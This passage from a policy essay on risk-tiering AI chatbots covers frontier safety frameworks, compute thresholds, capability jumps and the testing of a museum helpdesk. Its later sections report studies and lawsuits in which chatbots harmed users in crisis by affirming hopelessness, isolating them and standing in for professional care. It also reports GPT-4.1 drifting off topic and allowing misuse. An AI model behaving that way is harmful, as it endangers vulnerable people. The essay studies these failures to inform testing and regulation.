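| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Whatever the developer's framework sets out | Framework and a report on each new frontier model | Optional, but the developer must disclose their role |
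| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much as in California | Much as in California | Optional |

Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. The most useful thing a third state could add is a requirement for independent audits, because a developer that only has to publish a framework and follow it can comply by writing a weak one. These laws do little to help the museum directly because they address catastrophes rather than wrong answers at a helpdesk. They may still help its contractor, who can read the developer's published reports before choosing a model.

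### How developers decide that light testing is enough

Under SB 53, the amount of testing depends on the developers' own written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. Proper testing for these abilities is expensive, so the companies first run cheaper checks to see whether a model could be anywhere near a threshold.

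Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists as current in November 2025, compared each new model with the last one to have had a full assessment. The new model needed its own full assessment if it was notably more capable in risky areas, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better training methods), or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Otherwise the policy required no further testing. Smaller increases were counted together, so two successive threefold increases would make a ninefold one and trigger a full assessment. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 with one built around regular risk reports.

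OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers any release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. It covers new frontier models, but it covers minor updates and smaller copies of existing models only if their abilities have risen unexpectedly. OpenAI starts with automated tests of covered releases and uses slower work by experts to check that the tests measure the right thing.

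Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each critical capability so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches that capability. In the first version of its framework, in 2024, it aimed to test its models against these levels after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training.

Smaller developers can use METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template in which models well behind the leading ones get only low-cost evaluations at first. A model qualifies if its general ability is below that of the leading models at a fixed date, such as early 2024, and it scores well below those models and human experts on low-cost tests of hazardous skills. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare its model with this month's best and call it unremarkable, even if it was as capable as the most worrying model of the previous year.

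These approaches make sense in principle, but outsiders often can't tell whether a company has followed them. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They measure written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice. Nuclear power is a demanding standard for such a young industry, but a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't just a result of impossible criteria.

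Most of the companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, which a quick check for known dangers will miss. Many also used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, so a company can decide that a model needs little testing and nobody outside can show that it broke a commitment.

### GPT-4.1

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the report in which it normally describes a new model's safety tests. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so there would be no separate card.

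It was reasonable to treat GPT-4.1 as lower risk based on its capability. OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, and if those had not reached a dangerous threshold, GPT-4.1 was unlikely to. Repeating every weapons test would probably have been a poor use of scarce experts. But testing a model less doesn't justify publishing less about it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main way to be open about its safety testing. OpenAI had itself promoted them to governments as part of its approach to accountability. Because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, customers couldn't tell how thoroughly the company had tested it.

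Within days, outsiders reported problems that did not depend on the model being at the frontier. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, found that GPT-4.1 gave malicious answers more often than the older GPT-4o after both were further trained on insecure code. SplxAI, a company that sells security testing, ran about 1,000 simulated cases and reported that GPT-4.1 wandered off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. SplxAI had a commercial interest in finding faults. It suggested that the cause was the model's need for very explicit instructions, which a careful contractor could partly fix.

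The museum would need to know if a model tends to wander off topic. A contractor who switched to GPT-4.1 because it was newer might have weakened the chatbot's topic limit without realising it. Evans's result matters less to a museum that doesn't train the model further. Comparing the two models' capabilities would not reveal either problem.

A month later, OpenAI opened a public web page with the results of its safety tests, including GPT-4.1's scores on harmful content, attempts to bypass safeguards and made-up facts. It made the model available in ChatGPT the same day. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, one of the company's reasoning models, so the safety considerations differed from those for a frontier model. Publishing the scores addressed much of the criticism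 and can't have been much of a burden for OpenAI, so it is harder to see why they weren't available on the day of release.

The EU's Code might not have required a public report either. If OpenAI could have shown that GPT-4.1 was similarly safe to an earlier model for every risk, it wouldn't have had to publish a summary. It would still have had to give the AI Office its test results and reasoning, so at least one outside body could have disagreed.

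### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, whereas a proper capability test takes weeks and needs a finished model. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy", but considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach for now because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score, since a developer could stay below a benchmark threshold by not trying very hard to score well.

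The number of operations used in training can overstate a model's abilities. For example, the Commission describes a model trained to transcribe speech using 10²⁴ operations. That is above the threshold for general-purpose models, but the model doesn't count as general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. In the upper tier, the developer's right to contest the presumption addresses the same problem.

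Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, and it becomes more likely as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year (an invented rate), matching the 400-billion-parameter model's abilities would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations today, 1.8 × 10²⁵ next year and 9 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below the EU's threshold.

A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and get much of the large model's ability with far less compute. Technology's Legal Edge reports that smaller variants of a general-purpose model still count as general-purpose under the guidelines, but that status alone brings only the duties of the lower tier. Training compute also doesn't account for what a model gains later from new tools or more time to work on an answer.

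Defenders of the threshold reply that it was meant only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. *Recital 111* of the Act's preamble supports them, describing an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve, with benchmarks to supplement it. Article 51 gives the European Commission the power to make those changes. Defenders therefore consider it unfair to criticise the threshold for not being a full evaluation.

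The defence is convincing for models above the threshold, because their developers have to come forward and have every reason to object if they think the filter has caught a model by mistake. It is weaker for models below the threshold. An efficient model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the upper tier whatever its compute, and its developer is supposed to notify the Commission, but doing so means volunteering for expensive duties based on its own benchmark scores. If the developer stays silent, the Commission or its scientific panel has to identify the model without its help. The filter would be more trustworthy if every developer of a model somewhat below the threshold, say above 10²⁴, had to run a few cheap capability tests and send in the results. This requirement would cover the 70-billion-parameter model.

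Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out how people use the model. A regulator who lowered the capability threshold enough to include the model behind the charity's night line would also include thousands of harmless models. To find the night line, the regulator would have to ask who calls it and what they talk about.

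## Capability jumps after a tier is assigned

Whoever assigns a model to a low tier does so on a particular date, using a particular set of tests. Premise 3 of the argument for lighter testing is that this judgement can be right before anyone has fully tested the model, and premise 4 is that it stays right afterwards. A capability jump, meaning a gain that whoever assigned the tier did not anticipate, can undermine both premises.

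Jumps can happen in three ways:

- A model acquires an ability in training that its developer did not expect.
- Someone makes a finished model more capable with tools, extra training or more time to reason.
- A new, cheap model matches last year's best one, so "cheap" no longer means "weak".

The museum doesn't train models, but it could face all three at once when the vendor it rents its model from replaces that model with a newer one.

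### Abilities that appear in training

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, simple arithmetic, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero while training compute rose by several orders of magnitude, then climbed sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same climb only at about 10²³, so a developer who used one family's threshold to predict the other's would have been wrong by a factor of about five.

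Experts have also misjudged why a model failed. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture might be the reason and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM, which had about three times as many parameters but not the proposed architecture, later scored well above chance.

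In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the scorer gives credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, then:

P(whole task right) ≈ pᴸ

Here are six invented models on a ten-step task. Each is about ten percentage points better at the individual steps than the one before.

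| Model | Success on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| F | 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily, but success on the whole task barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On a 100-question test, model A scores zero about 91% of the time and model B about 55% of the time, so both may appear unable to do the task.

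Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jump in GPT-3 models' arithmetic became a smooth improvement when they counted how many digits of an answer needed correcting, rather than whether the whole answer was right. With more test questions, they found that even the smaller models did better than chance. Over 92% of the claims of emergence they examined on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, relied on two all-or-nothing measures.

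Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, a finer measure improved in small models whose headline scores were still flat, but it didn't predict the model size at which the headline score would rise.

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the cause, the jump can be dangerous. A cyberattack may fail unless all ten steps succeed, so the attacker cares about the last column of the table. Their argument helps testers, who can anticipate the danger by giving credit for individual steps. A developer who counts only completed attacks might put model B in the same tier as a model with no relevant skill.

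Later research suggests that changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two large multiple-choice exams, using two continuous measures as well as accuracy. All three measures improved only once the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. A developer can track the loss during training, but won't know the critical level for a dangerous skill until some model has crossed it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time, though only in models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

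Forecasting may improve. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, reports predicting when an ability would appear in individual training runs of small models, with a stated margin of error. To measure false alarms, Howe included 33 cases set up so that the ability could not appear. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the models that companies have published can't be used to test whether the method works for a particular training run of a large model. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make capability jumps easier to predict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly argues that the choice of metric partly explains many reported jumps, but that some reflect real transitions.

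For premise 3, this means a weak result from a smaller or half-trained version is not enough to put the finished model in a low tier. The developer has to test the finished model and should give it credit for partial success.

### Gains without a new model

A developer's tests can also be out of date soon after release, even if nobody trains a new model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, letting it choose among several attempts, and fine-tuning it (training it further on a small, specialised dataset).

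A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique. If a technique makes a model perform as well as one trained with five times the compute, its gain is 5. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 on at least some tests, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

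Toolformer was a 6.7-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much compute. The fine-tuning took roughly 0.1% of Toolformer's own training compute, so it would add very little to the total measured against a compute threshold.

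Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single figure. Access to a calculator makes a model better at arithmetic but probably not at persuasion. The figures also describe models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since built many of these techniques into their products, so the figures don't justify assuming that a current model could become five times as capable.

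Recent results still show large gains from the setup alone. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed for it.

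Those two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap remains when the effort is the same. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum effort, and 17.5% and 98.0% at low effort. The better setup also cost less, at about $17,000 against $26,000 for the maximum-effort runs, so the gain didn't come from spending more on the test.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI prefers the higher scores, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra support OpenAI's claim that the setup matters a great deal.

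ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard setup compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with its own provider's features. A regulator who assigns tiers by capability needs the second, higher score, because users will have those features too. If the regulator set a threshold at 80%, Astra's tier would depend only on which setup was used.

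None of this makes the museum's chatbot dangerous, since skill at puzzles doesn't threaten visitors. But the contractor might well switch on a memory feature so the chatbot can follow a long conversation about a family's visit. Tests of the model without that feature could then understate what the chatbot can do.

### Safety scores and the test setup

A model's setup can also change its safety score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and refusing harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the questions directly and through three kinds of scaffold, software that organises a model's work. One let the model use simple tools, one had a second copy of the model criticise its answer,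 and one split each question into parts and combined the results. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis in advance and scored 60,112 answers.

The first two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The scaffold that split up the questions lowered it by 7.3 points, but it often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing on the parts. When Gringras restored the options in a smaller test, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. At least some of the apparent drop in safety was therefore probably a measurement error.

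Gringras then ran a separate experiment on answer formats, putting the same 220 items to five models both as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. The size and direction of the difference depended on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice score | Open-ended score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
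| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

These shifts of about 5 to 20 points reflect both the answer format and the scoring method, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. They therefore don't show that models become safer when they answer in their own words. A museum should still be wary of a vendor who cites a single safety score, because its visitors won't ask the chatbot multiple-choice questions.

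Gringras, the study's only author, used one of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, to help build the testing software. Without that model, the drop from splitting up questions was smaller but still clear, at 5.6 points. No independent team has repeated the work yet. The study didn't test a document-search chatbot like the museum's, so its figures can't predict how that chatbot would behave. But they support testing the finished chatbot rather than relying on its model's scores.

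### Cheap models catch up

A regulator might exempt open-weight or cheap models because they are less capable than the best models on the market, but that may no longer be true a year after the rule is written.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. This is slightly more than its October 2025 estimate of three months and seven points. The four-month estimate may be too low, because at the average pace since 2024 the best models take nearly seven months to gain eight points. Both four and seven months are shorter than the time most legislatures need to amend a law.

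The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The paper reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

Small models from the leading companies are catching up in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini scored 149.3 on the index in March 2026, almost level with GPT-5, the company's flagship model seven months earlier. If the museum's vendor replaces an old flagship with a new "mini" model to save money, the chatbot may be no less capable.

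What this does to a list of exempt models depends on how the regulator defines the list:

- **Named versions** age fairly well, because the parameters of a published version do not change. But someone can still add tools to it, and if an open-weight model proves dangerous, nobody can recall the copies. The list also becomes less useful as vendors retire the versions on it.
- **A description**, such as "small open-weight models", ages badly. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that Google released in April 2026, scored 142.4. That is about the same as OpenAI's o1, the highest-scoring model at the end of 2024.
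- **A distance from the frontier**, such as "at least eight points behind the best model", lets in more capable models every year. At 14 points a year, the exempt models would gain about as much in 12 months as separates o1-mini from GPT-5.
- **A fixed level of ability** avoids that drift but soon excludes almost everything. The best model of February 2024 scored about 126.5, so a regulator who had set the limit there would now exclude even Gemma.

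The fixed level is the soundest of these for dangerous capabilities, because the harm a model can help cause does not shrink when its competitors improve. But it would be a poor test for helpdesks, because the museum would soon struggle to find a model that qualified, even though its chatbot was no riskier than before.

### The case that progress is steady

A low rating can still deserve some trust despite these examples, because the overall trend has been much more regular. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's o1 beat the previous record by about six points in December 2024, but from then until June 2026 no new record-holder beat the previous one by more than about three. A developer whose model is 20 points below a worrying level therefore has some reason to expect that its next minor update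 won't reach that level.

Clear failure on an easy task is also evidence that a model would fail harder ones, as with the models that fail even when testers show them the faulty code. The table of invented models supports this, since a model that gets only 60% of the steps right would complete a ten-step attack about six times in 1,000. Such failures are a sound basis for light testing if the testers drew out the model's full ability. However, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success would still have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

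The steady trend is weaker evidence about any particular ability. The average score across many tests can rise smoothly even if the score on each test jumps suddenly, as long as the jumps come at different times. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same contrast in earlier models, whose overall loss fell predictably while their scores on individual tasks often changed abruptly.

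The trend can also change. According to Epoch AI, the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 around April 2024, roughly when developers began to train models to reason at length. A forecaster who extended the old trend for two years would have expected a gain of about 16 points but seen about 30.

### Safety margins and retesting triggers

Future techniques might unlock abilities that a model doesn't show when tested. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a "safety buffer", in which developers start protective measures at levels of ability below those already identified as hazardous. For the ten-step attack, a developer might add safeguards once a model gets 70% of the steps right, although such a model would complete the whole attack less than 3% of the time.

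The margin has to cover everything that could happen before the next test:

margin = expected progress until the next test + gains from new tools and techniques + measurement error

Suppose a developer retests its latest model every six months. If scores on Epoch AI's index rise 14 points a year, the developer should allow seven points for progress between tests. Adding five points for new techniques (an invented figure) and three for error makes the margin 15 points. If the pace of progress doubled, the margin would need to be 22 points, and the developer might not notice the change in time. The index measures general ability rather than danger, so in practice the developer would use a test of the dangerous skill itself.

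A retesting trigger is an event after which the earlier result no longer counts. Anthropic's former rule required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. The six-month limit was important because a rule that counted only training compute would have missed many of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed, which produced gains above fourfold on some tests with little or no extra training.

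The museum needs simpler triggers, tied to changes that its staff or contractor can recognise:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Weaker topic limits or new factual errors | The full set of test questions, on the finished chatbot |
| The contractor adds a tool, such as ticket sales | Harm outside the conversation | Everything the tool can do, including under attack |
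| The contractor switches on memory | Leaks of personal details, or problems in long conversations | Long and repeated conversations |
| Staff edit the instructions or add documents | Wrong answers or leaks of internal files | Questions on the affected topics |
| Six months pass without a known change | A change that nobody reported | A sample of the test questions |

A trigger works only if someone learns of the change. Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, gained the ability to write its own answers while the charity that offered it believed it used only prewritten ones. The museum should require its contractor and vendor to announce changes in advance, and should rent a dated version of the model rather than the newest one. A dated version gives the museum time to test the replacement before the vendor withdraws the old one.

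### When the vendor swaps the museum's model

Suppose the vendor gives the museum a month's notice that a more capable model will replace the current one. The new model may be better at writing malware, but the museum can't test that properly and doesn't need to if the developer has. The chatbot still has no tools, so the extra ability gives it no new way to act. Premise 3 holds reasonably well here because the low risk depends mainly on the lack of tools, which the museum can check, and much less on the model being weak.

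The new model's behaviour is more likely to cause trouble, and a safety margin can't do much about it. A margin is useful for a quantity that tends to rise over time, such as skill at cyberattacks, but a chatbot's tendency to stay on topic can get better or worse with each new model, as the reports about GPT-4.1 suggested.

Scores for the model alone may not reveal the problem either. In Gringras's study, DeepSeek V3.2 had an average safety score of 70.2% when it answered directly, slightly above Llama 4's 67.0%. With the scaffold that split up questions, DeepSeek's score fell to 55.1% while Llama's rose to 67.9%. A contractor who used that scaffold and switched from Llama to DeepSeek to gain three points would have ended up almost 13 points lower. The lost answer options probably explain part of that reversal, but the contractor couldn't have discovered the reversal without testing the whole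 system.

The museum can do much of the necessary testing cheaply. Suppose the old chatbot breaks its topic limit in 1% of difficult test conversations, and staff want to detect a rise to 4% in the new one. They run 300 such conversations and reject the new model if it fails more than six times. This rule has about a 96% chance of catching the rise and only about a 3% chance of rejecting a model that is as good as the old one. The test would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 50,000 conversations.

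Under the earlier formula, testing after each swap appears worthwhile. If each swap brings a new 5% chance of a serious flaw, the museum's €400 test is worth €750 each time. With four swaps a year, the museum would spend €1,600 on tests worth €3,000.

Premise 4 is therefore false as the museum first stated it, because some changes after release will raise the risk. The museum can defend a weaker claim, that the risk stays low until someone changes the model, tools, data or instructions, and that the museum then retests before visitors use the new version.

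The charity's night line needs much more testing than this after a model swap. It can do serious harm through words alone, so its lack of tools does little to protect callers. People who know how distressed teenagers talk would have to test the new version before the charity let anyone rely on it, even if the vendor called the change a minor update.

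## Unplanned use and misuse of chatbots in low tiers

People can start to use a chatbot differently even if nobody changes it. The museum's revised claim, that its chatbot stays low-risk until someone changes the model, tools, data or instructions, doesn't account for this. A teacher might tell a class that the chatbot is good at history homework, or a widower who visits the museum often might begin to chat with it in the evenings. Only the six-monthly check might detect these new uses, because nobody at the museum has changed anything.

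A tier based on declared use is therefore partly a prediction of how people will use the chatbot. Premise 3 requires that prediction to be right before full testing, and premise 4 requires it to stay right while the chatbot is online.

### Telling misuse from unplanned use

Misuse means that the user intends harm, as when a man tries to get the museum's helpdesk to write scam emails about refunds. Unplanned use is good-faith use for something the provider did not design or test for, as when a girl on a school trip tells the helpdesk that she can't face going home.

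A refusal is the right reply to the man but could hurt the girl, so counting refusals can't show whether she is safe.

The man could also write his email himself or have any general assistant draft it, so the helpdesk adds little to the harm he can do, though it might hide his identity and leave the museum to pay for the computing. The girl is talking to the helpdesk because it is open on her phone, and a careless reply could do harm that would not have happened otherwise. For a chatbot without tools or confidential files, unplanned use is probably a bigger worry than misuse.

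A sender's intent isn't always clear from the message. Someone in a suicidal crisis may ask for the same information as someone planning to hurt another person. A refusal alone isn't enough for someone in crisis, so testers should treat such a request as unplanned use.

| What could go wrong | Tests that could reveal it | What those tests tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets help with a crime | Red-teaming and safeguard tests of the chatbot, dangerous-capability evaluations of its model | Harm to people who mean well |
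| A distressed user gets a harmful reply | Long simulated conversations, designed with clinicians | Kinds of user whom nobody simulated |
| Ordinary advice is unsafe for the person asking | Real transcripts, scored in light of what the user said earlier | What the user did afterwards |
| People adopt a use that nobody expected | User trials before release, transcripts and complaints after it | The first people affected |

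Simulated conversations also help with rare failures, which random sampling usually misses. A mishandled crisis, for example, requires two things to happen:

P(mishandled crisis) = P(a conversation involves a crisis) × P(bad reply, given a crisis)

Suppose, for illustration, that one museum conversation in 10,000 involves a crisis and the chatbot replies badly to one crisis in five. It would then mishandle one conversation in 50,000, or two a year if it has 100,000 conversations a year. If a tester simulates a crisis in every conversation, each has a one-in-five chance of a bad reply, so 30 independent conversations have about a 99.9% chance of producing at least one. The museum can run this test without knowing how often crises occur, but the simulated visitors must behave like real ones.

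### What the lawsuits allege

The lawsuits that American legislators cite concern companion chatbots and general assistants, not helpdesks. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become attached to a character on the companion platform Character.AI, died by suicide in 2024. Fraser (2024), in *Deaths linked to chatbots show we must urgently revisit what counts as 'high-risk' AI*, describes his mother's lawsuit, which alleges that the character had sexual conversations with him and failed to discourage him when they discussed suicide. Character.AI said it took users' safety very seriously and had added new protections. The Indian Express reported that Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits, including this one, in January 2026.

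The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that his interactions with ChatGPT led to his suicide. In October 2026, eight states also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults, in breach of state consumer protection laws, as the Associated Press reports in *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

These remain allegations, and a settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether they are true. The lawsuits also don't show how often such conversations happen, or what would have happened without the chatbot. But they make it hard for a provider to argue that it could not have foreseen a teenager in crisis confiding in a general assistant.

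### Simulated users in crisis

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested how deployed chatbots respond to people with suicidal thoughts. Most of the team works at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Their dataset, MIRROR-Eval, contains 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each.

The tests covered eight configurations of six products, using the products' public interfaces. Two are companion apps, Replika and Character.AI, the second tested with three of its characters (Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader). The other four are general models: Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

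An AI model played six users, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each user appeared at two stages, one with passive thoughts of suicide and one with an explicit plan. There were ten conversations for each combination, or 960 in total (8 × 6 × 2 × 10).

Another model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as confirming a user's hopeless beliefs, steering the user away from other people, or replacing professional care. It also checked for seven protective behaviours, such as giving a crisis contact. One reply could receive several flags. Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful-behaviour flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general models.

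| Configuration | Harmful-behaviour flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | about 17 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | about 16 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, Therapist | about 15 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% |

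(The figures marked "about" are calculated from other averages that Liao and colleagues published.)

Grok 4.3 is a general model, but its results put it in the worst group, with the companion apps. The other three general models averaged only about 2.7 flags. A law that covered companion apps and exempted general assistants would therefore miss one of the worst products in the study. Even the best product, Claude Sonnet 5, received at least one flag in 46.7% of its conversations.

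The results also cast doubt on the simple test of checking whether a chatbot notices that a user is in danger. Liao and colleagues rated Grok as fully recognising the risk in 85% of conversations, but it still produced five or more flags in 82.5%. The companion apps could sound sympathetic to users with passive suicidal thoughts, but rarely referred them to a crisis service. Referral coverage was 5.4% for companion apps and 82.9% for general models.

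Some products did worse as the danger became clearer. From passive thoughts to an explicit plan, Replika's average rose from 6.0 to 18.0 flags and Grok's from 8.9 to 15.1, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. A test that stopped at vague sadness would have made Replika look much safer than it was.

Character.AI's three characters ran on the same default model, so their similar scores suggest that a friendly character offers little protection. Best Friend, the friendliest, had 21.2 flags per conversation once users described a plan. Liao and colleagues can't determine whether the fault lies in the model's training, the written instructions or the product's design.

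The figures rely heavily on AI, with a model playing the users and a single model judging the replies. This could favour GPT-5.5, because OpenAI made both it and the judge. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but not the judge's labels, and only four accepted the definition of "substituting professional care". Liao and colleagues revised the rubric after the experts' comments. In the companion apps, flags for "substituting professional care" rose more than those for any other category when users described a plan, from 2.02 per conversation to 5.77.

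All six users were also written for Singapore, and some of them used Singlish, which models trained mainly on American or European English may handle differently. Twenty turns is short compared with a relationship that lasts for months. Even so, moderate bias in the judge probably wouldn't explain a gap as large as the one between Character.AI and Claude Sonnet 5. The small gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 is much less reliable. The team collected its data between May and July 2026, and any of these companies may have changed its product since.

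### Whether newer models are safer

Evidence conflicts on whether each new model handles vulnerable people better than the last. If each one did, unplanned uses would become less dangerous over time, and premise 4 would be fairly safe.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and mania, with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a mistaken belief or permission to do something risky. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine models, for a total of 810. A judge model then scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

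Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company. GPT-5, at 3.02, did better than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 1.02. The exception was Grok, whose newer version had the worst score of the nine models. MIRROR-Eval, which used different simulated users and a different judge, also put a Grok model in its worst group.

The simulated user had instructions to stay in character but also to look for replies that would make the chatbot fail. The audit is therefore red-teaming aimed at unplanned use, and its scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

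Its most useful results for testers concern who does the talking, and for how long:

- The same models scored better when the simulated user was psychologically healthy. A museum employee who chats with the helpdesk as themselves could easily miss the problem.
- Concern rose as conversations went on. Replies that were supportive in isolation, such as agreement and reassurance, could gradually strengthen a delusion or a dependence on the chatbot.
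- When the researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply with a safer one, the chatbot's later replies also improved, and the difference was still detectable five turns later.

The judge's scores agreed with individual clinicians' ratings (a correlation of 0.49) at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (0.41). This supports using an AI judge, but also shows how much clinicians disagree about which replies are worrying. The team tested nine models directly, without the consumer apps' filters and memory, and all nine were old by late 2026. Two authors have paid roles with Microsoft AI, which funded the clinicians' ratings and whose Copilot was not among the models tested.

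For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of these conversations, 15,555 were about health. A judge model rated 20.6% to 26.3% of the health conversations as high-risk, depending on the country.

In all four countries, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, but that model handled only 30 to 282 conversations in each country. GPT-5 therefore did better than GPT-4o with simulated psychiatric patients in one study but worse in real health conversations in the other.

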